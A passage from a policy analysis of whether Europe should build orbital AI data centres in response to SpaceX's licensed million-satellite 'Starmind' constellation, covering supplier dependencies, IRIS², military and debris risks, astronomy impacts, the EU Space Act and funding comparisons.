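| AI chips | Nvidia, with manufacture by TSMC in Taiwan | Weak: European chips can run small on-board computers, but none match Nvidia's for large AI models |
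| Networking | Cisco in the plan with Thales Alenia Space | Fair: Nokia makes routers but would have to adapt them for space |
| Launch | Ariane 6 for a few satellites, SpaceX for many | Good for a small system, weak for a large one |
| Laser links | Tesat, a German subsidiary of Airbus | Strong |
| Ground stations | Norwegian and Swedish operators, among others | Strong |
| Software | Nvidia for the chips, many suppliers for the rest | Mixed: Europe has AI models and open-source cloud software, but Nvidia's chips need Nvidia's software |

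Of the technologies on this list, Europe is strongest in laser links. Tesat's lasers have carried images from Copernicus satellites to relay satellites since 2016. Thales Alenia Space says that Europe has also mastered optical links to the ground. In early 2026 the company agreed with the French space agency CNES, the engineering company Safran and the satellite operator Hellas Sat to develop a laser system for the future Hellas Sat 5 satellite and a ground station in Cyprus, according to I-Connect007's *Thales Secures Military Navigation with TopStar Smart Receiver*. Even this project is not wholly European, because Hellas Sat belongs to Arabsat, an operator in Riyadh founded by the states of the Arab League.

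Europe also builds its own satellites. Airbus (2025) said its planned merger with the space businesses of Thales and Leonardo would strengthen Europe's strategic autonomy in space. The merger could help keep satellite manufacturing under European control, but the merged company would have to buy its AI chips from the same supplier as everyone else.

Some of these dependencies would cause harm much sooner than others. If the US banned chip exports to Europe, the chips already in orbit would keep working, and the system would shrink over about five years as its satellites wore out, which would give Europe some time to respond. If a foreign supplier locked the operator out of the network's control software, the whole system could stop the same day. Relying on American chips is therefore a smaller risk than relying on a network that someone else can switch off, and a European buyer with limited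 bargaining power should first insist on controlling the commands, keys and software updates.

This also suggests a better use of public money than trying to replace every foreign part. A European rival to Nvidia would cost many billions of euros and be far more useful to the thousands of data centres on the ground than to a few satellites.

### The case for working with Cisco

Thales Alenia Space and Cisco have not said who will supply the chips, rockets or ground stations for their system, so nobody can yet fill in the table for it. The only major foreign dependence they have announced is on Cisco for networking and security, the part of the system where remote access matters most.

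Guru Shenoy, a senior vice president at Cisco, said the company would bring to orbit its decades of experience building networks and security for many of the world's most critical systems. Delphine Knab, who is in charge of strategy at Thales Alenia Space, called the collaboration a milestone towards "a resilient European Space Computing ecosystem", Evertiq reports. Neither partner promised independence from American suppliers in these statements.

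Their case is reasonable if Cisco is only a supplier. Many European governments, banks and phone companies already use Cisco equipment, so orbital computers that work with it would be easier to connect to existing networks. Developing a European alternative for space would take time, and Thales Alenia Space wants its first capability by 2030. Security also depends on quality, since a badly designed European router could expose more data than a good American one.

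The case for European independence is weaker if Cisco also helps to run the system. Customers need to know who will operate the planned security and control tools, from which country, and whether the system can keep working if Cisco withdraws. ESPI's idea of "sealed" processing for sensitive data is a useful standard. Under it, the operator must be able to show EU control over everything from launch and ground stations to identity checks and incident response. Thales Alenia Space and Cisco have not published enough to show that their system would meet this standard.

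European projects have also had American partners before. Thales Alenia Space (2022) announced an agreement with Microsoft that covered digital systems on the ground as well as computing in orbit. Even ASCEND, which had "data sovereignty" in its full name, included the Belgian subsidiary of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American company. European companies evidently see some American technology as compatible with sovereignty, which is reasonable for equipment under European control.

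### What IRIS² could contribute

A European data centre in orbit needs a way to send results down when it is out of sight of its own ground stations. SpaceX can use Starlink for this, and the European equivalent would be IRIS², a planned EU constellation of about 290 communications satellites for governments and commercial customers. The EU signed a contract for it in December 2024 with a consortium led by the operators SES, Eutelsat and Hispasat. The project was to cost €10.6 billion, more than half of it public money, and provide full service from 2030.

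ESPI suggests using IRIS² as the secure link between orbital computers and data centres on the ground. A satellite over the Pacific that detected an illegal fishing fleet could then send the coordinates to Europe without waiting to pass over a ground station or using an American network. This would fill a gap in a European system. Edge computing would need little of the network's capacity because the results are small.

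ESPI also wants to add satellites to 8ra, a European project to connect up to 10,000 small data centres from different companies by 2030. Customers could then run software on any of the data centres or satellites under European rules. ESPI suggests testing this through an option in the IRIS² programme for at least ten satellites in a lower orbit. The Commission would pay part of the cost, and start-ups and other small companies could test new technology on the satellites.

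These ten satellites are the most practical part of the proposal, since they could test orbital computing without a new programme. The larger idea is harder to schedule, because Thales Alenia Space and Cisco want to start by 2030, and any delay to IRIS² could leave their first satellites without a European relay network. Their satellites would also need compatible laser or radio equipment, which the designers have to choose years before launch. IRIS² provides communications, so it would not reduce Europe's dependence on others for chips.

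### Military users and attacks on satellites

Defence ministries have the best reason to pay for European control. The GDPR doesn't cover national defence, and their main concern is whether a supplier, or the supplier's government, could cut off the service in a crisis. Thales Alenia Space and Cisco have reportedly approached some of these ministries.

In March 2025, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to a US government system that provided commercial satellite images, which Ukraine was using in the war against Russia. European armed forces that depended on an American orbital data centre would risk losing access in the same way. But a European computer in orbit would not have replaced the missing images. A ministry that wants to be independent also needs European satellites to take the pictures, such as the radar satellites that Rheinmetall and ICEYE are supplying to Germany.

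Processing data in orbit also makes a satellite's transmissions harder to jam, a military advantage unrelated to sovereignty. A jammer drowns a radio signal in noise. A satellite that has to send a full radar image needs a fast link, which is easy to disrupt. One that sends only the positions of ten tanks can transmit slowly and repeat the message, which makes it much more likely to get through.

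Laser links are even harder to jam. A typical beam between satellites might spread to only about 15 metres after 1,000 km, and the receiver only picks up light from a very narrow range of directions, so an attacker would have to be almost in line with the beam. However, clouds block laser links to the ground, and switching to radio in bad weather makes the connection easier to jam.

Hackers can disrupt a satellite service by attacking its ground network. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian hackers broke into the ground network of KA-SAT, a communications satellite that Viasat operates over Europe. They disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems without damaging the satellite. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines. An orbital data centre would have the same weakness, so a defence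 ministry would need to examine the ground network as carefully as the spacecraft.

The satellites are also vulnerable to attack. Their orbits are predictable, and nobody can hide them in a bunker or send a repair crew. The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed their own satellites in missile tests. Russia's test in November 2021 produced more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. A constellation of many small satellites could survive the loss of a few, although the debris might hit others. A 10-megawatt station like those in ESPI's cost model would be a far easier target.

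A nuclear explosion in space would threaten every satellite in low orbit. Within months of the American Starfish Prime test in 1962, trapped radiation had disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. Ordinary AI chips, chosen because they are cheap and fast, would probably be among the first to fail.

Storing an extra copy in orbit can still make a country's data safer. A flood, a power cut or a missile strike on a data centre in Europe would not damage a satellite. EU Space reports that participants in the May workshop discussed this difference in risks as a reason to combine ground and orbital data centres. Governments can get much of the same protection more cheaply on the ground. Estonia keeps copies of essential state records in a data centre in Luxembourg, under a treaty that gives the servers protections like those of an embassy.

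Sharing satellites between military and civilian customers would also put civilian data at risk. If an army uses an orbital data centre to find targets, its enemy may be able to attack the satellites lawfully, and any hospital records stored on them could be lost.

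## What say does Europe have over satellites that the United States licenses?

Europe has almost no say over whether SpaceX launches Starmind, but it has some say over whether SpaceX can sell Starmind's services to Europeans. The United States can license a million satellites without any other country's consent, and no international body limits the number. A European government can close its market to a foreign system, but the satellites would still pass overhead, share orbits with European spacecraft and burn up in the atmosphere.

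### How one country's licence affects everyone else

The Outer Space Treaty leaves orbits open to all countries. It makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorize and supervise them. Countries must also have "due regard" for one another's interests. A country that expects another's plans to cause harmful interference can ask for consultations, but it can't veto the plans.

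The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, provides the closest thing to an international permit. A government files a plan on an operator's behalf, and later applicants generally have to avoid interfering with that operator's signals. Vale notes that this first-come, first-served system regulates low orbits only indirectly. An operator has seven years to start using its frequencies. After that, it must launch 10% of its satellites within two years, half within five and all of them within seven, the same spacing as Starmind's deadlines in the US.

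These rules discourage governments from reserving frequencies they don't use, but they set no maximum number of satellites. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites on behalf of the start-up E-Space. *Large or bright satellite constellations* (Hainaut, 2026) cites a count of almost 1.8 million planned satellites worldwide, including close to 200,000 in two Chinese constellations.

Starmind depends on the ITU even less than most systems do, because it will communicate mainly by laser and use radio only as a backup. The ITU's radio rules stop at 3,000 gigahertz, far below the frequency of laser light.

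Each country controls radio transmitters on its own territory, so a foreign satellite operator needs permission to serve customers there. In April 2022 France's highest administrative court cancelled Starlink's right to use frequencies in France because the regulator had not consulted the public. The regulator held a consultation and approved Starlink again two months later. The case shows that a European country can stop a service, but the ruling did not affect the satellites.

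### Collisions and avoidance manoeuvres

Starlink satellites made about 300,000 manoeuvres in 2025 to avoid possible collisions, more than 30 each. At that rate, a million satellites would together make about one manoeuvre every second. The number is high partly because SpaceX moves a satellite when the chance of a collision exceeds about 3 in 10 million, while many operators wait until it reaches 1 in 10,000.

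No international rule determines which of two satellites has to move to avoid a collision. In 2019 ESA moved its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus out of the way of a Starlink satellite after a fault in SpaceX's alert system kept SpaceX staff from seeing that the risk had risen. Operators now share data much more systematically, but still by agreement.

In its March 2026 reply to critics, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments*, SpaceX argues that Starmind would occupy only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km. It gets this figure by drawing a tube one kilometre wide around each planned orbit. The arithmetic is right, but the figure is little guide to safety, because satellites can still collide where their orbits cross, even if those orbits fill a small share of the space.

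SpaceX gave the FCC a layout with about 1,500 orbits. Some would hold more than 11,000 satellites each, spaced about 4 km apart. About 250,000 other satellites would fly at altitudes between 686 and 718 km. The EU's Sentinel-1 radar satellites orbit at 693 km, so they would constantly cross this traffic. In 2016, a particle a few millimetres across damaged a solar panel on one of the Sentinel-1 satellites.

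SpaceX's best evidence is its record. It says it has only one inactive satellite in orbit after launching more than 10,000 Starlinks. It also plans to release the Starmind satellites at low altitude first, so that any with serious faults will fall back to Earth quickly. But Starlinks fly at around 550 km or lower, and dead satellites stay in orbit far longer at Starmind's planned altitudes. If one satellite in a thousand failed there, SpaceX would leave a thousand large objects that nobody could steer. The final debris plan that SpaceX must still submit to the FCC will therefore be the most useful document for European space agencies to examine.

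If a Starmind satellite hit Sentinel-1, Europe could claim compensation from the United States, but only if it could prove fault. The UN's liability convention requires proof of fault for damage in orbit, but not for damage on the ground.

### Soot and metal in the upper atmosphere

Rockets release soot directly into the stratosphere, where it stays for years, whereas rain washes out soot near the ground within days or weeks. Researchers at University College London calculated in 2022 that a tonne of soot from rockets warms the atmosphere about 500 times as much as a tonne from sources on the ground. Starship burns methane, which should produce less soot than Falcon 9's kerosene, but few measurements exist for methane rockets.

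SpaceX cites a 2022 report by the US Government Accountability Office that put the effect of rocket launches on total stratospheric ozone at much less than 0.1%. There were fewer than 200 launches worldwide that year. Meeting Starmind's final deadlines would require about 5,000 Starship flights a year, so SpaceX can't use the 2022 figure to show that the programme would be harmless.

Old satellites also pollute the atmosphere when they burn up. Much of their aluminium turns into fine particles of aluminium oxide, which may speed up reactions that destroy ozone. In 2023 a team led by the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA reported that about 10% of the sulphuric acid particles it had sampled in the stratosphere contained metals from rockets and satellites.

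SpaceX's reply also cites European research. When the FCC approved 7,500 Starlink satellites in 2022, it relied partly on two ESA studies that had found the effect of re-entries negligible compared with other human activities. Nobody had proposed a million satellites at the time. If Starmind's million satellites weigh two tonnes each and last five years, about 400,000 tonnes would burn up each year. Estimates of the material from meteoroids vary widely, but many fall between 10,000 and 40,000 tonnes a year. Satellites also contain a much larger share of aluminium than meteoroids.

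Scientists still know little about what the particles do, so this doesn't prove serious damage. SpaceX acknowledges the gaps and says it will start with far fewer satellites than the maximum, measure the effects and adjust its plans. That is sensible, but SpaceX doesn't say at how many satellites it would pause or what result would make it stop.

### What a million satellites would do to telescopes

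The most detailed European objection comes from the European Southern Observatory (ESO), an organization of 16 European countries that operates telescopes in Chile. Working with Britain's Royal Astronomical Society and the International Astronomical Union, it sent the FCC a response based on Hainaut's study. Hainaut works for ESO, which has a stake in keeping skies dark, but the study is peer-reviewed and its code is public.

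Satellites reflect sunlight, and one that crosses a telescope's view during an exposure leaves a bright streak. Hainaut modelled a five-minute exposure with a camera on ESO's Very Large Telescope (VLT). Each streak spoils a strip 5 arcseconds wide in an image 360 arcseconds across, or about 1.4% of it, so astronomers lose more of the image as the number of streaks grows.

Brightness matters more for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, an American telescope in Chile that photographs a much larger area of sky. A bright satellite overloads its detectors and produces extra false streaks. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, with higher numbers for fainter objects. Magnitude 7 is just too faint to see with the naked eye, and magnitude 6 is 2.5 times brighter. The table shows Hainaut's results for about 100 minutes after sunset. The lower figures are for a telescope pointing straight up, and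 the higher figures are for a telescope pointing low in the sky on the Sun's side.

| Satellites | Magnitude | Streaks in a VLT image | Share of VLT image lost | Share of Rubin image lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,526 communications satellites | 7 | 0.15 to 0.8 | 0.1% to 0.6% | – |
| 1 million | 7 | 4 to 12 | 6% to 16% | 1% to 3% |
| 1 million | 6 | 4 to 12 | – | 39% to 100% |
| 1 million | 5 | 4 to 12 | – | 100% |

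For comparison, the VLT loses less than 3% of its observations to equipment faults and about 10% to bad weather. In the model, losses in the worst part of the sky reach 28% with a million satellites. With a tenth as many, they would be about 2.8%, just within the 3% that ESO accepts for faults, which is why Hainaut advises keeping the total number of satellites below about 100,000. Starmind alone would reach that limit at its 2035 deadline.

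SpaceX told the FCC that it aims to keep the satellites fainter than magnitude 7 by shading them and turning their panels and radiators away from the Earth. That would prevent most of the damage to Rubin's images but do little for the VLT, which is so sensitive that even much fainter satellites leave streaks. Hainaut thinks magnitude 7 may be optimistic for spacecraft with such large panels. At magnitude 5, close to 2,000 satellites would be visible to the naked eye an hour after sunset, compared with the 4,000 to 5,000 stars a person can typically see.

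Hainaut's model probably exaggerates the losses late in the night. About half the satellites would be in dawn-dusk orbits, above the horizon only around twilight, but the model spreads them more evenly around the Earth. Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026) find in *Rings in the Sky* that the result depends heavily on how tightly operators keep such orbits together. Tight orbits would form dense arcs, while loose ones would interfere with the whole sky. They conclude that without dimmer satellites or firm limits on their number, visible satellites would outnumber visible stars at certain times of night.

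The other half of SpaceX's layout would be bad for observatories. Its satellites would travel between about 30 degrees north and 30 degrees south, and would spend the most time near those two limits, where they turn back. The VLT is at 25 degrees south, Rubin is at 30 degrees south, and Europe's large observatory on the Spanish island of La Palma is at 29 degrees north.

Observations support the general concern that satellites interfere with astronomy. *The Impact of Artificial Space Objects on Optical Astronomy* (2026) concludes from 32 million brightness measurements from 2025 that a million satellites could compromise nearly all short-exposure, wide-angle images for several hours a night. *Satellite Streaks in HETDEX* (2026) reports that satellites are already a common nuisance in a Texas-based survey of distant galaxies, and that the problem has grown with the number in orbit.

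Starmind's deliberate signals should be rare, so radio astronomers have less to fear from them, as SpaceX argues well in its reply to the American Astronomical Society (AAS). But electronics also leak radio waves. In 2024 astronomers using LOFAR, a radio telescope centred in the Netherlands, reported that newer Starlink satellites leaked up to 32 times as much as the first generation. A satellite with more than 100 kilowatts of computers on board could leak more still, and SpaceX doesn't mention this problem in its reply. It does discuss the heat from the radiators, which infrared telescopes can detect, and says no widely accepted limits exist for it yet.

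### Why the FCC required no environmental review

The FCC responded to all of this by saying that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. The AAS replied that the FCC should consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can.

In the US, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. SpaceX gave the FCC several reasons not to conduct such a study for Starmind. It argued that NEPA excludes decisions with "effects located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States". Even if the law applied, FCC rules treated satellite licences as harmless unless an objector could show extraordinary circumstances. SpaceX added that the FAA reviews the launches.

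At the end of September 2026, the FCC voted to exempt satellite licensing from environmental reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026).

SpaceX's argument about jurisdiction is weak on the facts, because metal particles from re-entering satellites also spread through the stratosphere above the United States, and the satellites would leave streaks in American telescope images too. The argument from the FCC's rules has more legal support. In 2024 a federal appeals court agreed that the FCC didn't need a full review for Starlink, but that case concerned 7,500 satellites, and Starmind would have a million. The FAA's reviews don't substitute for a full FCC review, since they cover launches and not the satellites' effect on the night sky.

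The FCC could also have approved Starmind in stages. In January 2026 it authorized 15,000 second-generation Starlink satellites in total and deferred a decision on the rest. In 2022 it had required SpaceX to work with the US National Science Foundation on protecting astronomy. It could have approved 10,000 Starmind satellites on similar terms and waited for measurements before deciding on more.

ESO condemned the decision on 26 November (Lausson, 2026, *Un million de satellites pour l'IA de Musk*). Its director general, Andreas Kaufer, said Starmind would "fundamentally alter the night sky for everyone on the planet" and called for international mechanisms to assess such projects.

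ESO can still challenge the decision in the United States. Because FCC staff made the decision, anyone it harms has 30 days to ask the commissioners to review it, and can go to court if they refuse. The earlier ruling makes success unlikely, and even if ESO won, neither Congress nor the FCC would have to limit the number of satellites.

European astronomers may get more from talking to SpaceX directly. In its reply, SpaceX promises to work with NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Rubin Observatory on brightness, but it mentions ESA only in connection with atmospheric models and offers nothing specific to ESO. SpaceX should be willing to give European observatories the same data on satellite positions and brightness that it gives American ones, since this would take little extra effort.

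### The EU Space Act

The EU's main attempt to influence foreign operators is the Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2025. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before the Act can become law. Vale was still citing the Commission's proposal in April 2026.

The proposal would apply to satellites launched from 2030 onwards. A foreign operator that offers space services or data in the EU would have to appoint a representative there and join an EU register. To qualify, it would have to meet EU rules on collision avoidance, debris, cybersecurity, and light and radio pollution, and calculate its environmental footprint. The Commission could instead accept an operator's compliance with its own country's rules, if it judged them equivalent. The Commission would have trouble judging US rules equivalent, because the FCC says that astronomy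 is outside its remit.

The Act would impose stricter rules on larger constellations, with the highest category starting at 1,000 satellites. It would not set a maximum, so a million satellites would be acceptable if each met the brightness rule. This approach would protect the naked-eye view better than the VLT's observations.

Whether the Act would apply to Starmind depends on its customers. If SpaceX used the satellites only for American customers, it would offer nothing in the EU, and the Act would not apply, even though the satellites would pass over Europe just as often. If a European company rented computing directly from SpaceX, the EU would have a much stronger claim to jurisdiction, though even this isn't certain. Vale suggests that the Act may need broader definitions of "space-based data" and of the companies that provide it, to cover satellites that process data sent up from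 the ground.

The chatbot user in Lyon is an even harder case. The user may pay an American AI company that rents chips from SpaceX and doesn't tell its customers where the chips are. The AI company operates no satellites, and SpaceX has no contract with the user. Unless the final text explicitly mentions computing, SpaceX could argue that it sells an ordinary cloud service to another American company.

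The EU could put pressure on SpaceX through Starlink, which sells services in Europe and will carry Starmind's data. Under the Act, SpaceX would have to register its new Starlink satellites. But the rules would apply only to those satellites, so making Starlink's access to the European market depend on Starmind's behaviour would need a separate legal basis. Restricting Starlink would also harm the many rural Europeans who have no equally good connection, and Ukraine's army, which relies on the service.

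### The FCC's proposal to mirror foreign rules

In response to foreign restrictions, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) plans to vote in December 2026 on a proposal to treat foreign satellite companies the way their home countries treat American ones (Neenan, 2026, *FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing*). FCC Chairman Brendan Carr said that foreign countries had begun to regulate American operators very differently from their own. *FCC Considers Reciprocal Restrictions on Foreign Satellite Operators Amid US-Europe Tensions* (Faleti, 2026) links the plan to disputes over spectrum and licensing.

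Approving the proposal would open a public consultation and not restrict anyone immediately, but it could still affect the negotiations in Brussels. SES of Luxembourg, one of the companies leading IRIS², became much more dependent on American customers when it bought the satellite operator Intelsat in 2025. Companies in this position have good reason to urge European governments to avoid a dispute.

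If the US copied the EU's rules exactly, it would do Europe little harm, provided the EU applied those rules to everyone. A European satellite that already met the EU's brightness limit could easily meet an identical US limit. The stricter rules for constellations of more than 1,000 satellites would matter even less, because even IRIS² will be well below that size.

For the same reason, Americans can call these rules discriminatory. A threshold of 1,000 satellites would formally apply to every operator, but among Western companies it would mainly affect SpaceX and Amazon. The US government objected to the Space Act in November 2025 as a burden on American companies. The EU's best defence is to base each threshold on measured harm, as Hainaut does with 100,000 satellites, so that it can show why the rule exists. It has less evidence for a threshold of 1,000.

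### Would a European constellation help the case for limits?

Some Europeans hope that having their own satellites would give them more influence. It would make their demands more credible. At present, Europe gives up almost nothing by calling for fewer satellites, and SpaceX can dismiss the call as an attempt to slow down a competitor, an accusation it has already made against Amazon and Viasat. If Europe flew orbital computers that met strict limits on brightness and debris, it could show that the limits were practical. It would also have its own measurements, and a filing at the ITU that later operators had to respect.

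But a government that has paid for a constellation also has to protect it. European manufacturers would lobby for looser rules, and a system seeking American customers could face FCC restrictions that mirror Europe's own. ASCEND's planned orbit at 1,400 km would be especially hard to justify because debris stays up so long at that altitude.

If the world accepted Hainaut's ceiling of 100,000 satellites, the 64,526 communications satellites in the study would leave room for about 35,000 others. At 120 kilowatts each, these could supply 4.3 gigawatts of computing. A one-gigawatt European system would need about 8,300 satellites, almost a quarter of the places left for the whole world. China, India and the United States would be unlikely to accept that as restraint. Operators could ask to use bigger satellites to get more computing from each place, but those would be harder to keep dim.

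A few dozen satellites that process Europe's own images would take up less than 0.1% of the total, so Europe could fly them and argue for a limit without being hypocritical. It could do so at the ITU's next world conference in late 2027, where governments are due to consider protecting radio telescopes from the combined interference of large constellations. Each European country has its own vote, and 46 of them usually prepare common positions, but they would need support from other regions. A decision on radio interference would also not limit the number of satellites that communicate by laser.

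## What do Europeans propose to do, and how good are their arguments?

Most Europeans who have published proposals want to begin with small demonstrations in orbit, but they disagree about what should come next. ESPI wants a large programme that could end in commercial data centres, while participants in an EU workshop wanted to see evidence first. Europe could also wait and spend the money on the ground, or refuse to take part for environmental reasons, though no prominent European body appears to have argued for either. The case for a demonstrator is much stronger than the case for building a large system now, because satellites launched today would wear out about when cheaper ones became available.

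### Who is responding to Starmind

Most of the proposals are older than the licence. ESPI made its recommendations in November 2025, two months before SpaceX applied. The European Parliament's briefing and the workshop followed in April and May 2026, at least six months before the FCC's decision.

ESO's statement is the clearest European response to the licence itself. ESO called for international bodies to assess such projects and argued that dimming each satellite can't make up for launching a million of them. It also said it supports rules that balance innovation in space with protection of the night sky. In the statement, ESO took no position on whether Europe should build its own orbital data centres.

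The Thales Alenia Space and Cisco plan probably coincided with the licence by chance. Seglsten (2026), in *Europeisk satellitt-samarbeid kan gi Musk konkurranse om datasenter i rommet*, reports that the companies signed their agreement on 2 December. The article mentions SpaceX's licence, but the journalist makes that connection, not the companies. Large companies also rarely negotiate a partnership in a week.

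Three days later, Euronews' *SpaceX, gardien de l’espace* (2026) reported an industry figure's warning that European satellites could end up stuck on the ground, with SpaceX controlling access to space. Europeans already had this complaint about launches before Starmind, but it would become more serious if SpaceX kept most of its Starship flights for its own satellites.

### ESPI's large programme

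ESPI recommends two stages. In the first, Europe would test components and working methods through two existing programmes. One is ESA's General Support Technology Programme, which turns engineering concepts into products that can fly on future missions. The other is the EU's scheme for demonstrating and validating technology in orbit, which helps companies with launch and operating costs. Europe would start with edge computing, secure storage and connections between satellites and cloud services.

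In the second stage, the EU would start a European data centre initiative going "beyond R&D and demonstration", with a phased plan for possible commercial use. ESPI wants it funded from the EU's 2028–2034 budget, as one of the "moonshot" projects proposed for Horizon Europe. ESA would add support through ARTES, its satellite communications programme. Thales Alenia Space has a similar ambition, and its ASCEND study aimed for one gigawatt before 2050.

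Jermaine Gutierrez, the report's lead author, said Europe has to choose between leading and watching "others define the future of computing" (Desmarais, *Europe risks falling behind in space data centre race, new report warns*). Europe's experience with rockets lends some support to this warning. In 2014 ESA's members chose an expendable design for Ariane 6. SpaceX landed its first booster a year later, and Europe still has no reusable rocket. If a government waits for proof that a technology is profitable, its competitor may already have ten years of experience.

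But that history supports testing early more than building early. A modest European programme of landing tests in 2014 would have cost far less than a fleet of reusable rockets, and it would have given ESA's members better evidence when they chose a design. ESPI's own cost model also weakens its case for a large system, because a gigawatt in orbit can compete only if chips last a long time and launches become much cheaper. Europe can't get launches that cheap for decades without Starship or something like it.

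ESPI also uses a misleading market figure. The €535 billion it cites for 2030 is a forecast for the global market for all data centres, nearly all of which are on the ground. Desmarais's article presents the same figure in a way that could easily lead readers to mistake it for the size of the orbital market. If orbital data centres won 5% of the total market, they would earn about €27 billion a year worldwide, and companies with their own cheap rockets would probably take most of that.

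The recommendation doesn't specify a budget, or a test result that would make Europe stop after the first stage. The lack of a stopping condition worries me less than it would in a finished programme, but governments would need to set one before paying.

### Starting with satellites and defence

Participants in the Brussels workshop on 13 May 2026 were more cautious. According to EU Space, speakers said the technology was not ready, common standards did not exist and business models were largely unproven. Participants asked for small demonstrators first and discussed what Europe still lacks, including specialized electronics, cooling systems, software and robots for assembly. They expected even a technically sound design to struggle to get beyond a demonstration if it lacked credible answers on cost, revenue and risk.

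Some of this work is already under way. ESA Φ-Lab's *From AI-eXpress to cognitive cloud computing in space* (2025) describes a commercial constellation that runs AI on board Earth-observation satellites. The Italian company Planetek Italia leads the project, which is being developed under an ESA programme.

The defence industry wants to go further. SatNews reported that in February 2026 Marco Brancati, technical director of Leonardo's space division, called for total sovereign control of military data, from the sensor in orbit to the soldier or weapon that acts on it. Leonardo part-owns Thales Alenia Space and would sell much of the equipment, so Brancati has a commercial interest in the idea. But armed forces do need fast results that no foreign supplier can cut off.

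Edge computing is Europe's most convincing option because it already has customers, the computers are small and Ariane 6 can launch them. Critics can fairly ask why it needs a public programme when companies such as EDGX already sell it. Governments could respond by placing orders instead of giving grants. For example, a coastguard could pay to receive ship positions within ten minutes and let suppliers decide whether to put a processor on each satellite or have several satellites share a computer in orbit, so that governments don't have to commit public money to either design in advance.

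Faster processing also increases the risk that military users will miss errors. If a satellite sends down only the positions of ten objects it has identified as tanks, analysts have no image to show them that three are tractors. A sensible system would send each position with a small cut-out of the image, which takes far less transmission capacity than the full image, and store the original for later checks.

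ESPI is only partly right to call edge computing a stepping stone to large data centres. Engineers can reuse the software that recovers from radiation errors, the laser links and the experience of running computers remotely, but they learn much less about power and cooling. A 100-watt computer gives off about as much heat as a person sitting still, while a satellite like SpaceX's has to get rid of more than a thousand times as much. The success of a fire-detection satellite would therefore be a poor reason to approve a gigawatt data centre.

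### Waiting and building on the ground

Vale's briefing gives the best support for waiting, though it doesn't recommend waiting or represent the Parliament's official position. Vale finds no insurmountable technical barrier and says orbital data centres might be feasible even with current technology. The main obstacle is economic. Vale calls the estimate that they would cost three times as much as data centres on the ground "mildly optimistic" and notes that opinions differ on whether even that much optimism is justified.

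Vale also gives reasons to doubt demand forecasts. Investment in AI might be a bubble, other kinds of model could replace today's, and more efficient chips could reduce the need for electricity. Each of these would weaken the case for orbit, since orbit's main attraction is power that developers can't get on the ground.

If the barrier is economic, Europe can wait for others to bring costs down. SpaceX is already paying to develop Starship, and Nvidia is adapting its computers for space. If both succeed, European companies could buy cheaper launches and better hardware in the 2030s without having paid for the failures. Meanwhile, the money that orbital data centres would require buys much more computing on the ground.

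Europe can also get more control over its data with data centres on the ground. Thales is launching a cloud service in Germany that uses Google Cloud's technology. A new German company that Thales fully owns and controls will run the service, which Thales aims to make generally available by the end of 2026. It will work alongside the S3NS service in France, so customers can keep copies of their data in two countries. A ministry that wants protection from a fire or a power cut could use it years before any orbital data centre is ready.

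Supporters of orbital data centres can reply that a data centre on the ground can't process a satellite's images before the satellite sends them down. This argument is decisive for edge computing, which means processing data close to where it is collected. Supporters can also reply that new data centres on the ground still need grid connections. That argument is weaker, because some regions of Europe have spare power and orbital data centres are unlikely to offer much capacity before today's queues for grid connections have cleared.

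They can also point out that cost and technology are hard to separate. In ESPI's model, the large stations beat data centres on the ground only if the chips last more than three years. Nobody knows whether they will, but engineers can find out with a test in orbit. Vale is right that the main barrier is economic, but a technical demonstration could still show how large the cost problem is.

### Declining for environmental reasons

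Europe could refuse to build orbital data centres because they might damage the night sky and the atmosphere. The scientists who warn about this damage mostly ask for limits. IET's *Astronomers call for 100 000 satellite cap to protect the night sky* reports the best-known proposal, which would leave room for a small European system.

The atmospheric warnings also concern very large numbers of launches. *Data centers en orbite* (Rochefort, 2026) reports that scientists worry the race to build orbital data centres could multiply launches and re-entries by 100. Vale counts about 300 launches in 2025, so a hundredfold increase would mean about 30,000 a year, six times what Starmind would need at the peak of its schedule. Reaching that number would take several projects of Starmind's size, and SpaceX would have trouble launching one.

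A much smaller programme could still fail on environmental grounds. Vale warns that an orbital data centre may produce more emissions over its lifetime than one on the ground, and ASCEND's favourable result depends on a cleaner rocket that nobody has built. Until Europe has that rocket, it makes sense to refuse a gigawatt project that is meant to help the climate.

Rejecting even small projects makes less sense. If Europe stayed out, there would be just as many Starmind satellites, and one demonstration launch would add about a third of one percent to the 2025 launch total. Satellites that spot wildfires or illegal fishing may also do more environmental good than harm. The environmental objection is strong against a large system, but for a handful of satellites it supports strict rules on brightness and disposal more than a ban.

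### How the sums compare

Europe plans to spend far more on ground-based AI computing than anyone has publicly requested for orbit. On 13 November 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. She spoke 12 days before the FCC's decision, so she was not responding to Starmind.

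| Purpose | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ASCEND study | €2 million | Spent |
| ESPI's proposed programme | None named | Proposal |
| Thales Alenia Space and Cisco | Not announced | Looking for partners |
| European Innovation Council, all space technologies since 2021 | €300 million | Allocated |
| European Innovation Council, AI since 2021 | €725 million | Allocated |
| Seven AI gigafactories | About €30 billion | Planned |

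The gigafactories would cost an average of €4.3 billion each, more than 2,000 times the budget of ASCEND, though ASCEND is a study and should cost far less than a data centre. A more useful comparison would be how much computing the same money could buy on the ground and in orbit.

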